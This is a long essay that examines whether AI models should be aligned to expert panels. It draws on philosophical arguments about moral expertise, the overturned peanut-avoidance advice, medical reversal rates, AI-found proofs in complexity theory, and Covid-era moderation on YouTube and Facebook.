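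Defenders of moral expertise can point to partial checks, such as testing candidates on cases that almost everyone agrees about or seeing whether they contradict themselves. These tests would expose some bad judges, but they would not show who is reliable on contested cases. Schuster and Kilov compare the problem to face recognition. A system trained on clear photographs of Barack Obama may recognise him in a blurred one, and its makers can confirm this because they know who is in the picture. The same system may fail to recognise Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, if it was trained on too few photographs of him. Nobody can tell whether a contested moral question is more like the blurred photograph of Obama or a photograph of Rudd.

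A medical ethicist trained MedEthEx, an early AI system, by judging cases such as a patient's refusal of treatment. The system then predicted what that ethicist would advise in new cases. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so its developers had to choose one without an independent way to tell which was right.

In a 2011 article, the philosopher David Archard, who later chaired the Nuffield Council, argued that moral philosophers are not moral experts and should not want others to defer to them. His reason was that modern moral theories rest on common-sense morality, which ordinary people already understand and use. Philosophers may develop it more fully, but he argued that deferring to them would still conflict with people's autonomy and with democracy. He did not think that philosophers' disagreements or the difficulty of identifying experts ruled out moral expertise.

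One possible reply to the first part of Archard's argument is an analogy with linguistics. Linguists take their evidence from what ordinary speakers find acceptable, yet they know things about a language that its speakers do not. Similarly, a philosopher could show people that two of their moral convictions conflict. But those people would still have to decide which conviction to give up, and the philosopher's training does not obviously entitle him or her to decide for them. The reply therefore does not answer Archard's point about autonomy and democracy.

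### The same dilemmas in a different order

Researchers can at least test whether philosophers' moral judgements are more stable than other people's. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, gave moral dilemmas in varying order to professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics. In the best-known dilemmas of this kind, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one version, someone can switch it onto a side track, killing one person. In another, the only way to stop it is to push somebody into its path. People who consider the pushing case first tend to judge the switching case more harshly, although the order has no bearing on whether either act is right.

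The order affected all three groups by similar amounts. It also substantially influenced which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. This is a problem for Singer's argument because philosophers are supposed to use principles to correct unreliable reactions to particular cases, and here the reactions seem to have shaped the principles.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) then tested hundreds of people with graduate degrees in philosophy and a comparison group with graduate degrees in other subjects. Besides trolley problems, they used a version of a dilemma that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. In the original, a disease threatens 600 people. When Tversky and Kahneman described the options by the number of people saved, 72% chose to save 200 for certain over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When they described the same options by the number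 of deaths, only 22% chose the certain outcome.

Order and wording again substantially affected the philosophers' judgments, no less than they affected the comparison group's. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* also reports that the effects were no smaller among participants who knew the type of problem, already had a stable opinion or claimed expertise on the issue. Making participants pause and think about other ways to describe the case did not reduce the effects either.

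Voting can magnify an effect like this, as it does a tilt in recruitment. If reversing the order of two dilemmas raised the share of philosophers who approve of an action from 45% to 60%, the probability that a majority of nine panellists approves would rise from 38% to 73%. A developer could reduce the problem by giving panellists the items in different random orders.

Some philosophers had hoped that their training would protect them from such effects. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this argument the expertise defence. Tobia et al. explain that the defence requires philosophers' intuitions to be different from other people's and better. In their two experiments, philosophers' intuitions were sometimes different but did not appear more reliable. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann later tested expert ethicists for five well-known biases and found that they showed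 some of them, but had a slight advantage over laypeople in some cases.

These experiments tested answers to short, artificial puzzles. A philosopher who writes a book about embryo research considers the cases in many orders and has to answer critics. Warnock's committee members worked for two years and reported that their feelings changed as they examined the evidence. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence against a long inquiry than against the quick verdicts that developers usually collect from panels.

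### A chatbot against a newspaper ethicist

If professional training does not make moral judgements more stable, people might look for moral advice elsewhere. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o, then OpenAI's latest model, with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes *The New York Times*' advice column "The Ethicist". They asked 900 people to rate advice from both on 50 dilemmas from the column. People rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports no significant difference in how nuanced people thought the advice was. In an earlier part of the research, people also slightly preferred a GPT model's moral explanations to those of ordinary Americans.

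Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, had found something similar when 299 American adults compared moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by humans without knowing the source. But the humans were university undergraduates, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the model's advantage to its style. Appiah is a far stronger opponent than an undergraduate, but style could explain that result too. Newspaper readers may want wit or a firm opinion from a columnist, while raters in a study may prefer gentle, thorough advice.

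Goldman warned that a fluent performance can look like expertise to a novice, and ratings of moral advice have the same weakness. The ratings show which adviser was right only if the raters could already tell which advice was correct, in which case they had little need of an expert. A partial exception is that people can recognise a good argument they would not have thought of themselves. Even so, Dillion and colleagues measured *perceived* expertise, as their title says. Their result shows that people may be willing to take moral advice from a language model, which makes it more important to know who chose the model's values.

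The ratings also do not establish a right to decide for others. People who write to Appiah have asked for his opinion and can ignore it. A model trained to match his judgements would give those judgements to millions of people who had not chosen him as an adviser.

### Why knowing better does not put someone in charge

The philosopher David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that even if moral experts existed and everyone could identify them, their expertise would not give them the right to rule. He imagines someone telling a would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know that a patient should exercise more, but this does not entitle the doctor to force the patient to do so. Estlund calls inferring authority directly from superior knowledge the expert/boss fallacy.

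Estlund adds that power is legitimate only if its justification is acceptable to all qualified points of view, which roughly means all reasonable ones. People can reasonably disagree about who the moral experts are. A Catholic and a utilitarian would choose different members for a committee on embryos, and each could reasonably refuse to be ruled by the other's committee. Even a rule that gave more power to the well educated would fail this condition, because educated people may share biases that nobody has yet identified, and these could do more harm than their education does good. Democracy avoids the problem by not ranking citizens' judgement. Estlund still wants decisions to be good, and argues that democracy is legitimate partly because its decisions tend to be better than chance.

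In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan defends a form of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. He accepts that greater knowledge does not entitle anyone to rule, but argues that incompetence can disqualify someone from ruling. If a jury ignores the evidence and convicts a defendant, the defendant can fairly complain that nobody should go to prison because of such a verdict. Brennan thinks citizens have the same complaint when ignorant voters choose their government. The remedies he discusses include extra votes for people who pass a test of political knowledge, and a council of experts that could veto laws but not make them.

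Brennan's supporters can also use Estlund's condition against democracy. Some reasonable people object to majority rule, so if one reasonable objection is enough to rule out a system, there might be no system that meets the condition. Schuster and Kilov concede that universal agreement is hard to achieve even under ideal conditions, but they think it plausible that everyone has good reason to accept the basic structure of a democratic society.

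Brennan's argument is strongest where others can check competence. A test can show whether voters know which party controls the legislature or whether unemployment has risen. If McGrath is right, no similar test can show who is competent to judge the moral status of an embryo. Brennan's argument therefore gives some support to a panel that corrects a model's factual claims, but much less to one that chooses its values. His jury example is also an argument against a panel whose experts spend only seconds on each answer, because their credentials do not make that procedure competent.

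### Choosing a model's values by a fair process

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, applied this line of thought to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argued that developers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, rather than try to identify the true moral theory and build it into a machine. One way is to look for values that people already share for different reasons, such as human rights. Another is to ask which principles people would choose if they did not know their position in society. A third is to combine people's actual views through voting or discussion.

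Gabriel and Geoff Keeling developed the idea in *A matter of principle?* (2025). They criticise two common alignment targets: following the user's intentions, and being "helpful, honest and harmless". They think both give too little guidance when a model's actions affect people with conflicting interests. For example, an assistant that negotiates a rent increase for a landlord may help the landlord and harm the tenant. They also think neither target justifies the model's behaviour to everyone it affects. Gabriel and Keeling therefore propose that developers align models with principles that come from a fair process. On this view, even a panel with excellent moral judgement would not be enough, because the people affected would have had no fair part in choosing the principles.

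A fair process is hard to design, and collecting public opinions does not by itself provide one. Schuster and Kilov give the example of whether past drug or alcohol abuse should affect a patient's place on an organ transplant waiting list. In a referendum, citizens could debate a stated policy and would know what their votes meant. If developers instead trained a model on thousands of people's judgements about individual patients, those people would not know what rule the model would learn or how their answers had affected it. Schuster and Kilov conclude that such training gives people who reasonably disagree neither good evidence that the model is right nor a good political reason to accept its decisions.

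An expert panel does no better on the second count, since it gives most of those people no say. One advantage it has over mass training is that a small group can write down its principles and reasons. The Warnock Committee did this, and the public then had six years to argue about its proposals before elected politicians voted on them. A developer could likewise ask ethicists to draft principles and publish their disagreements, then let a more representative body choose among the principles. People would still disagree about who should belong to that body, especially for a model with users in nearly every country, since no parliament represents them all.

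## Peanut avoidance: expert advice that a trial overturned

Advice about feeding babies, unlike the Warnock Committee's limit, can be tested by experiment. Researchers can give two groups of babies different food and count how many in each group become ill. From the late 1990s, British and American experts advised parents to keep peanuts away from infants at high risk of allergy. In 2015, a trial found that high-risk infants who avoided peanuts were about five times as likely to become allergic to them as those who ate them. This was a medical reversal, in which a stronger study finds that an established practice does not work or does harm.

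### What the experts advised and why

Peanut allergy usually lasts for life and can kill. In 1996, when it seemed to be growing more common, the Committee on Toxicity, which advises the British government on chemicals in food, set up a working group. The group asked whether children became allergic because they had been exposed to peanuts too early, perhaps in the womb or through breast milk.

According to the Committee on Toxicity's *Annual Report 2008*, the group found some support for this idea but judged the data inconclusive. A link was biologically possible, and many children reacted the first time they were known to have eaten peanuts, which suggested that they had already been exposed to them in some other way. The group thought it would be unwise to discount the possibility, so in 1998 it advised as a precaution that mothers in families with allergic conditions "may wish to avoid"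 peanuts while pregnant or breastfeeding, and may wish to keep them out of the child's diet until the age of three. It also asked for more research.

The advice became firmer as others repeated it. Hannah (2000), in *Peanut Allergy*, told New Zealand's doctors that pregnant women in such families "are advised to avoid" peanuts. She added that the British report had "confirmed" earlier advice from a local immunologist, although the British group had called its evidence inconclusive. A reader in New Zealand would have seen two authorities agree and had no reason to suspect that neither knew much.

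The American Academy of Pediatrics, the professional body for children's doctors in the United States, issued its own advice in 2000 in *Hypoallergenic infant formulas*, by Baker, Cochran and colleagues. The paper mainly covered what to feed babies who react to ordinary formula, but it also gave advice on solid foods. According to the medical publisher Skyscape, it recommended that high-risk infants wait until age one for cow's milk, two for eggs, and three for peanuts, nuts and fish. The advice rested partly on studies in which babies who drank hypoallergenic formula and started allergenic foods late had less eczema than babies on unrestricted diets. Those studies changed several parts of the diet at once, so they could not show the effect of delaying peanuts alone, and less eczema does not necessarily mean less peanut allergy.

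European specialists had considered much the same evidence. *A systematic review of the role of hydrolyzed infant formulas* compares their recommendations with the American ones. The American doctors told breastfeeding mothers of high-risk infants to give up peanuts and tree nuts, and to consider giving up eggs, cow's milk and fish. The European societies recommended no special diet for mothers. The RAND/UCLA researchers had to convene a second panel to find out whether it would agree with the first, but here a second panel already existed, and it disagreed with part of the American advice.

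### The withdrawal and the trial

The Academy replaced its statement in January 2008. The abstract of the new report, *Effects of early nutritional interventions on the development of atopic disease* (2008), calls the old dietary recommendations "provisional". Its reviewers found no convincing evidence that delaying solid foods beyond four to six months protected children. In Britain, the Committee on Toxicity reviewed the research again that year with four outside allergy experts. In December, the board of the Food Standards Agency decided to recommend that ministers revise the advice, according to Nutrition Insight's *Agency's board recommends peanut advice is revised* (2008). *Recent Advances in Management of Pediatric Food Allergy* dates the formal withdrawal to 2009.

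By then some researchers suspected that the advice was increasing peanut allergy rather than preventing it. Peanut allergy was about ten times as common among Jewish children in Britain as among Jewish children in Israel, who had a similar genetic background. *Recent advances in understanding and preventing peanut and tree nut hypersensitivity* explains that British parents typically kept peanuts away from their children, while Israeli parents often gave babies Bamba, a peanut-flavoured corn snack, as one of their first solid foods. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the comparison could suggest, but not prove, that eating peanuts early protected children.

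George Du Toit and colleagues tested peanut avoidance in the LEAP trial (Learning Early About Peanut Allergy), published in 2015. They recruited infants aged four to 11 months who had severe eczema, an egg allergy or both, and pricked each baby's skin with peanut extract. A raised bump is a sign of sensitisation, meaning that the immune system already responds to peanut, although the child may still be able to eat it safely. The researchers excluded 76 infants with bumps larger than four millimetres because these babies were probably allergic already.

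They randomly assigned the other 640 either to avoid peanuts until age five or to eat them regularly. The group eating peanuts had about six grams of peanut protein a week, over at least three meals. *Consensus communication on early peanut introduction and the prevention of peanut allergy* equates this to 24 grams of peanuts. At age five, the children ate peanut under supervision to test whether they were allergic. The table combines figures from that paper and *Dietary Intervention during Weaning and Development of Food Allergy*.

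| Skin test at the start | Infants analysed | Allergic at five, avoided peanut | Allergic at five, ate peanut | Infants who must eat peanut to prevent one allergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reaction | 530 | 13.7% | 1.9% | 8.5 |
| Small reaction (1–4 mm) | 98 | 35.3% | 10.6% | 4 |
| All | 628 | 17.2% | 3.2% | 7.1 |

Eating peanut prevented the most allergies per child among infants already sensitised to it, for whom avoidance might have seemed most prudent. *Prevention of Food Allergy* describes a follow-up in which the protection lasted after the children avoided peanut for a year.

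LEAP did not test the British advice exactly. The 1998 group defined high risk by family history of allergy, whereas LEAP chose babies who already had severe eczema or an egg allergy. The trial also changed only what the babies ate, so it did not test the advice to pregnant and breastfeeding mothers. Experts dropped that advice because good evidence for it never appeared, not because a trial had shown it did harm. In the Academy's next report, Greer, Sicherer and Burks (2019) still found no evidence to support restricting mothers' diets.

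### New guidelines and later allergy rates

The Academy endorsed introducing peanut early to high-risk infants in 2015, the year the trial came out. In 2017, a panel convened by the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases issued fuller guidelines. The panel recommended peanut at four to six months for infants with severe eczema or an egg allergy, usually after an allergy test, and at about six months for those with milder eczema. Other infants could start peanut along with other solid foods. LEAP had studied only the first group, so the advice for everyone else still depended heavily on the panel's judgement.

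*Guidelines for Early Food Introduction and Patterns of Food Allergy* (Gabryszewski and colleagues, 2025) compared the medical records of young children in the United States before and after the advice changed. The share with a diagnosed peanut allergy fell from 0.79% to 0.45%, a drop of about 43%. The records did not show what the children had eaten, and doctors may have changed how they diagnosed allergies. In Australia, Soriano and colleagues (2022) found that far more parents gave their babies peanut in the first year of life after the advice changed, but the share of infants with a peanut allergy went only from 3.1% to 2.6%, a difference that could have been chance. LEAP is good evidence that eating peanut early and regularly protects high-risk infants, but it is less certain how much a guideline can reduce allergies across a whole population.

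The old advice did not start the rise in peanut allergy. On the Isle of Wight, peanut allergy and sensitisation roughly tripled between children born in 1989–90 and those born in 1994–96, all before the 1998 statement. Rates did not rise further among children born in 2001–2. The advice may have prevented a fall, but nobody can measure that from these figures.

### What a model should have told parents in 2005

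A chatbot aligned to the British and American advice still in force in 2005 would have told parents of high-risk infants to avoid giving them peanuts until age three. Paediatricians grading its answers would probably have agreed with one another, since they could all consult the same documents. Physicians' criteria for HealthBench Professional also mostly match guidelines, so a rubric from 2005 could easily have awarded points for the wrong answer.

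Among 1,000 infants like those in LEAP, about 172 would have become allergic if their parents had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 32 if the parents had fed them peanut.

The developer could have done better without foreseeing LEAP. A model could have told parents that British and American experts suggested waiting as a precaution, that the British group considered its own evidence inconclusive, and that no trial had isolated the effect of peanuts. It could also have said that European specialists did not ask mothers to change their diets. Training on the experts' recommendation alone would have discarded these facts, all of which were known in 2005.

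Parents would still have had to decide what to feed the baby, and many would reasonably have followed the experts. UK Parliament records show that in July 1998 the health minister Tessa Jowell called avoidance a "sensible, precautionary measure". The word "precautionary" suggests that avoidance was safe even if the theory behind it was wrong. But it was sensible only if avoiding peanuts could not itself cause allergy, which nobody had shown.

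A panel can even be right about which theory is more likely and still recommend the worse option. Suppose its members had thought avoidance was 70% likely to prevent three allergies per 100 infants and 30% likely to cause 14 extra, the increase LEAP later found. On average, avoidance would then cause about two extra allergies per 100 infants (0.3 × 14 − 0.7 × 3 = 2.1), but the panel would still vote that it probably helps. To give good advice, a developer would need the experts' estimates of the size of the possible benefits and harms, as well as their verdict.

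The LEAP researchers doubted the official advice, but Nursery World's *A unique child allergies in a nutshell* reports that they told parents to keep following it while results were still about five years away. This was defensible, because their hypothesis was promising but unproven, and peanuts can kill a child who is already allergic. A model could have given the same advice and mentioned that a trial was under way.

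Giving every parent the same answer would also have made the mistake harder to discover. Researchers noticed the possible benefit of eating peanut early only because British and Israeli parents fed their babies differently. If one chatbot had persuaded parents in both countries to withhold peanut until age three, the difference in allergy rates might never have appeared, and fewer people would have had a reason to run the trial.

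### How often trials overturn established practice

Peanut avoidance is one memorable case, and it says little about how often medical experts are wrong. Prasad and colleagues (2013), in *A Decade of Reversal*, tried to count such cases. They screened 2,044 original articles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 1,344 concerned a medical practice, and 363 tested a practice that was already established. The results for those 363 were:

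| Result for the established practice | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 146 | 40% |
| Reaffirmed | 138 | 38% |
| Inconclusive | 79 | 22% |

Herrera-Perez and colleagues (2019) extended the search to *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and later years of the *New England Journal*. They reviewed 3,017 articles reporting randomised trials and found 396 reversals, or about 13%. The 13% is a share of all the trials, including those of new treatments, while the 40% is a share of only the tests of established practices, so the lower figure does not show that medicine had become more reliable.

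Neither figure is the share of all expert advice that is wrong. Large trials are expensive and take years, so researchers tend to run them when they already doubt the advice. Nobody is likely to run one to test whether insulin helps people with type 1 diabetes, for example. Leading journals may also be more willing to publish a trial that overturns a common treatment than one that confirms it.

Suppose doctors follow 1,000 established practices, of which 100 do not work. Researchers have some idea which ones those are, so they test 40 of the 100 bad practices and 60 of the 900 good ones. If every trial gives the right answer, the trials reverse 40% of the tested practices, even though only 10% of all practices are bad. They would also reverse about 40% if 400 of the 1,000 practices were bad and researchers chose which ones to test at random.

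The bias could run the other way too. Some bad practices escape testing because doctors are so sure of them that they consider a trial unethical, or because nobody will pay for one. In the example, the 60 bad practices that nobody tested would still be in use. The studies also count practices rather than panel verdicts. Doctors may adopt a treatment that no panel recommended, and a panel may recommend one with a clear warning that the evidence is weak.

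The 40% figure does show that once informed people have begun to doubt a treatment, its established use is poor evidence that it works. Developers are especially likely to consult a panel on such disputed questions, because they can look up the answers to undisputed ones.

### Disputes that a proof can settle

A medical trial rarely ends all argument the way a mathematical proof can, because someone must still judge whether its results apply to other patients. In 2026, AI systems found proofs that settled two questions in theoretical computer science on which researchers had held opinions for decades.

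The first question concerned 3-SAT, a logic puzzle. A computer receives a list of conditions, each satisfied if at least one of three statements is true, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". It must decide whether any assignment of true and false satisfies every condition. Trying all the assignments takes about 2ⁿ steps for n variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, holds that faster methods exist but all need at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed number c above zero.

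In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the hypothesis is false. Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the new algorithm's running time is, apart from smaller factors, 2 raised to a power of order n·log log n/√(log n). The fraction multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, though very slowly, so the power eventually falls below cn for any fixed c > 0. A stronger version of the hypothesis, SETH, implies the original, so it is also false.

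Not all experts expected the hypotheses to be true. There was "no consensus" on either, according to the abstract of *A Tutorial on the Likely Worst-Case Complexities of NP-Complete Problems*, a talk at the Institute for Advanced Study. In *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, Ryan Williams thought the stronger hypothesis was false, though he knew this was the minority view. Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that researchers could not be "completely confident" in assumptions such as SETH, though he did not expect anyone to disprove them soon.

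The second question was how fast a computer can multiply two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers). The method taught in school takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found one that takes about n^2.81, and by 2024 others had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. It cannot go below 2, because the answer has n² entries. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, notes that many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. In October 2026, OpenAI reached 9/4, or 2.25, and on November 24 it proved that no method can do better. For matrices with a million rows, ignoring constant factors, n^2.25 is about 32 times n².

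In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues expressing "extreme confidence" over the decades that the exponent was 2. He had no strong argument for a higher number, but doubted them because they had no strong argument for 2 either. If a developer had asked a panel of these colleagues for the correct answer, they would have closely agreed on the wrong one.

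Mathematicians limit the damage from such mistakes by calling a statement a theorem only when someone has proved it, and a conjecture when many people merely believe it. A model asked in 2025 for the exponent of matrix multiplication would have been correct to answer "unknown, at most about 2.371, and many researchers expect 2". The 1998 peanut statement carried a similar label, "precautionary", but medicine has no rule requiring people who repeat the advice to keep the label.

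A proof also removes the need to count experts or examine their credentials. Both results came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Fortnow had not verified the refutation himself, but he considered it safe to assume that the hypothesis was "toast". He was still deferring, though to a checking procedure whose reliability does not depend on how many people like the conclusion.

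These two surprises need the same caution as the medical reversals. In Computational Complexity's *NP is Hard* (2018), Fortnow criticised people who cited past surprises as a reason to doubt the field's most famous conjecture, that P and NP differ. He wrote that they were ignoring "the vast majority of theorems that went the way we expected", and that the field had seen no surprise on that scale since the early 1990s. Most theorems still go the way experts expect. In November 2026, AI systems also proved the Riemann hypothesis, which most mathematicians had expected to be true. But the long period without surprises ended when a powerful new method of finding proofs arrived, which shows the limits of relying on a track record.

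A conclusion can still be true after the assumption behind it fails. Many results showed that some other problem must be hard if the hypothesis is true. Fortnow points out that those problems may still be hard, though these results no longer give a reason to think so. The peanut advice was in a similar position between 2008 and 2015. Experts had withdrawn their support for avoidance, but the trial had not yet shown that the opposite advice was better.

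### Experts corrected the experts

Allergy specialists overturned the peanut advice. Parents could not have run a trial with 640 infants, and the doubts that led to the trial came from researchers who compared allergy rates in two countries. The Committee on Toxicity asked for more research when it gave the advice and reviewed that research ten years later. Hardwig's argument for deference still holds, because a parent in 2000 had good reason to think that the committee knew more than anyone else they could ask, even though its advice turned out to be harmful.

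A layperson who knows that experts are sometimes wrong still does not know which advice to ignore, and rejecting all of it would have been much worse than following it. A parent who did the opposite of whatever paediatricians recommended would have been right about peanuts but would also have refused vaccines and infant car seats. In the example of 1,000 medical practices, someone who rejected them all would have avoided 100 that did not work and missed 900 that did. Even among the practices that Prasad and colleagues counted, where researchers often had some reason for doubt, trials reaffirmed nearly as many as they reversed.

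AI systems made both of the computer science discoveries, which complicates the claim that only experts can correct experts. Human specialists still did much of the follow-up work. Within days of the refutation, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs of it, and several researchers independently re-derived the faster method for multiplying matrices. AI may increasingly find experts' errors, but that gives a layperson no more reason than before to trust an unsupported hunch over a specialist.

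This is a strong argument for deferring to a field that keeps testing its own advice, but a weaker one for training a model on the verdict a panel gave in a particular year. The experts withdrew the advice after ten years, and a trial overturned it after 17. The correction depended on researchers who were free to doubt the official position in public, and that freedom matters more when someone enforces the position. A developer can keep a model's answers closer to the state of the field by recording the date and evidence behind each piece of advice, checking for new trials, and training the model to mention serious research that points the other way. A parent who asked such a model in 2008 would have heard that the experts had withdrawn their advice, that eating peanut early might protect the baby, and that a trial was testing this.

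## Covid-19 on social platforms: official positions as the test of truth

Researchers who doubted the official advice on peanuts could say so in public while they tested it. During the Covid-19 pandemic, YouTube and Facebook removed many posts and videos that contradicted health authorities. One official position from 2020, that the virus was not airborne, turned out to be wrong. Facebook also banned the disputed claim that the virus was man-made, then lifted the ban within four months.

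### What YouTube prohibited

In April 2020, YouTube's chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, told CNN that the site would remove anything that went against World Health Organization (WHO) recommendations, Dawn reported. A YouTube spokesperson told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the rule covered claims contradicting medical authorities "on the treatment, prevention, diagnosis or transmission of the virus". That October, YouTube extended the rule to claims about vaccines.

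In August 2023, YouTube merged dozens of medical rules into three categories: prevention, treatment and denial. It still tested claims by whether they contradicted health authorities (YouTube, 2023). The next version of its *Medical misinformation policy* prohibits claims about how a disease spreads if they contradict WHO or a country's own health authorities. A moderator could apply this rule without weighing any evidence, by treating the official guidance as the ground truth and comparing a video with it.

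The policy applied only to content that posed a serious risk of egregious harm, and it allowed exceptions for videos that discussed a particular study or included opposing views from medical experts. A first violation usually brought a warning, and three later strikes within 90 days closed the channel.

YouTube had removed about 200,000 videos by October 2020, according to an executive's testimony quoted by Raskin (2025). By August 2021, it had removed over a million, and YouTube (2021) gave false cures and claims of a hoax as examples of what it removed. Facebook had removed more than 16 million pieces of content under its rules on Covid-19 and vaccines by May 2021, Rappler reports. These totals show how widely the companies enforced their rules, but not how many of the removed claims were false.

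### Whether the virus was airborne

People infected with Covid-19 breathe out particles of many sizes. If the virus spread mainly in large droplets that fall to the ground within a metre or two, keeping apart and washing hands would be good protection. If it also spread in particles small enough to float, people would need ventilation, less crowded rooms and better masks.

WHO chose the first explanation early. Its position changed in stages, which Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Contandriopoulos (2021), in *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game*, and Nogrady (2024) trace:

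| Date | WHO's position |
|---|---|
| 11 February 2020 | The director-general calls the virus airborne, then corrects himself and says he meant droplets |
| 28 March 2020 | A "fact check" on Twitter states that "COVID-19 is NOT airborne" |
| 9 July 2020 | A scientific brief concludes that spread through aerosols from breathing, speaking or coughing "has not been demonstrated" |
| October 2020 | WHO publicly acknowledges the importance of airborne spread |
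| March 2021 | WHO publishes a roadmap on indoor ventilation |
| December 2021 | WHO adds airborne spread to its official document on transmission |

The July brief came three days after an open letter from scientists who thought WHO was wrong. The letter had 239 signatories from 32 countries, in fields including virology, aerosol physics, medicine and building engineering, according to QUT's *We ignore COVID-19 airborne spread indoors at our peril* (2020). The letter, Morawska and Milton's *It is time to address airborne transmission of coronavirus disease* (2020), cites a restaurant outbreak in which researchers who reviewed video records saw no direct or indirect contact between the three parties. It also uses evidence from other viruses, such as influenza, which people can exhale in a form that stays infectious in the air.

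A few weeks later, members of WHO's infection-control advisory group published an article that rejected significant airborne spread. Greenhalgh and colleagues found that the article supported the droplet theory with only three reports: one of spread within a family, one of a hospital patient whose air samples contained no virus, and one of a flight on which nobody became infected. Critics replied that the advisers had treated a lack of evidence for airborne spread as evidence against it.

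Blaming WHO for not knowing in March 2020 what researchers learned later would be unfair. But Soumya Swaminathan, who was its chief scientist, said in November 2022 that WHO should have made the October 2020 announcement much earlier, given the evidence available at the time.

A video from April 2020 saying the virus was airborne would have contradicted WHO on transmission, which YouTube's rule prohibited. It is unclear whether YouTube removed any such videos. The published totals do not break removals down by claim, and the later policy's examples of transmission claims were of a different kind, such as that 5G networks cause Covid-19 or that the disease is not contagious.

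### Who sat on WHO's advisory group

According to Greenhalgh and colleagues, most members of the advisory group were hospital clinicians with specialist training in infectious diseases. They were also committed to evidence-based medicine, which gives most weight to randomised trials. Aerosol scientists instead measure how far particles travel, how long they float and whether they carry live virus. Greenhalgh's *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* (2021) argues that the group made only limited use of such evidence in 2020.

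The clinicians' field also had its own assumptions about the physics. Its textbooks treated particles larger than five microns (thousandths of a millimetre) as droplets that soon fall, but particles of up to 100 microns can travel long distances through the air. The field also assumed that if people mostly caught the virus at close range, droplets must be responsible. But infection at close range fits both theories, because floating particles are also most concentrated near the person who exhales them.

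This shared source of error weakens Condorcet's argument for majorities. Twenty clinicians who had learned the five-micron rule could agree without any of them having tested it. Medical panels' ratings vary with their members' specialties, but here the missing specialists also knew about a kind of evidence the others tended to discount.

Greenhalgh and colleagues were not neutral, since they had argued elsewhere that the virus was airborne, and they inferred the advisers' reasoning from public documents without interviewing them. WHO staff and advisers give a different account in *Evolution of WHO COVID-19 mask guidelines amid intense demands for rapid advice* (Ford, Hamilton Hurwitz and colleagues, 2024). They describe a guideline group set up in June 2020 with 33 members from 22 countries, whose fields included engineering and occupational health. They also write that infection-control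 advice had mentioned ventilation since January 2020.

Both accounts can be largely true, since a broad guideline group could have worked alongside a narrower advisory group. Ford and colleagues also report that WHO brought in experts on ventilation and aerobiology in August 2020 because it needed a wider range of views on how the virus spread. That was a month after the open letter and more than four months after WHO told the public that the virus was not airborne.

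Part of the dispute was about how much proof a government should require before it pays for a precaution, which is a question of values that aerosol physics cannot settle. According to The BMJ, some members of WHO's infection-control committee pointed out that redesigning ventilation systems against a threat not yet fully proven could divert poorer countries' resources from treating patients. Lidia Morawska, who organised the letter, answered that opening windows was the first thing to do.

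In November 2021, WHO began a consultation to agree on terms, which led to its *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology* (2024). The report replaced the division of particles by size with the term "infectious respiratory particles", and used "transmission through the air" for both inhaling particles and having them land on the eyes, nose or mouth. Health agencies in the United States, Africa, China and Europe accepted the definitions, but Zimmer (2024) reports that the experts could not agree on how to stop the different kinds of spread. One participant called the result "lowest common denominator terminology that everyone could live with". A model trained on the report would learn the agreed terms but very little about practical questions such as when a nurse needs a better mask.

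### Whether the virus was man-made

At first, Facebook decided which Covid-19 claims to remove based on the harm they could cause. In April 2020, it removed those that could lead to imminent physical injury, such as the claim that drinking bleach cures the virus. It labelled other claims that fact-checkers rated false and showed them to fewer people.

On 8 February 2021, after consulting WHO and other health organisations, Facebook began removing a longer list of "debunked claims". Rosen's *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (2020), a page that Facebook kept adding to, includes the claims that Covid-19 "is man-made or manufactured", that vaccines do not work and that they cause autism. The evidence on the virus's origin was much thinner than the evidence on vaccines. Researchers had tested Covid-19 vaccines in trials with tens of thousands of people, and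 large studies had found no link between vaccines and autism.

The best evidence that the virus was not man-made came from its genome. In March 2020, Kristian Andersen and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* that its features did not look like deliberate engineering. The day after Facebook's announcement, an international team that WHO had sent to Wuhan called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely", but within days WHO's director-general said all hypotheses remained open. In May 2021, 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that a natural origin and a laboratory accident were both still viable. President Biden then announced that US intelligence agencies were pursuing rival theories.

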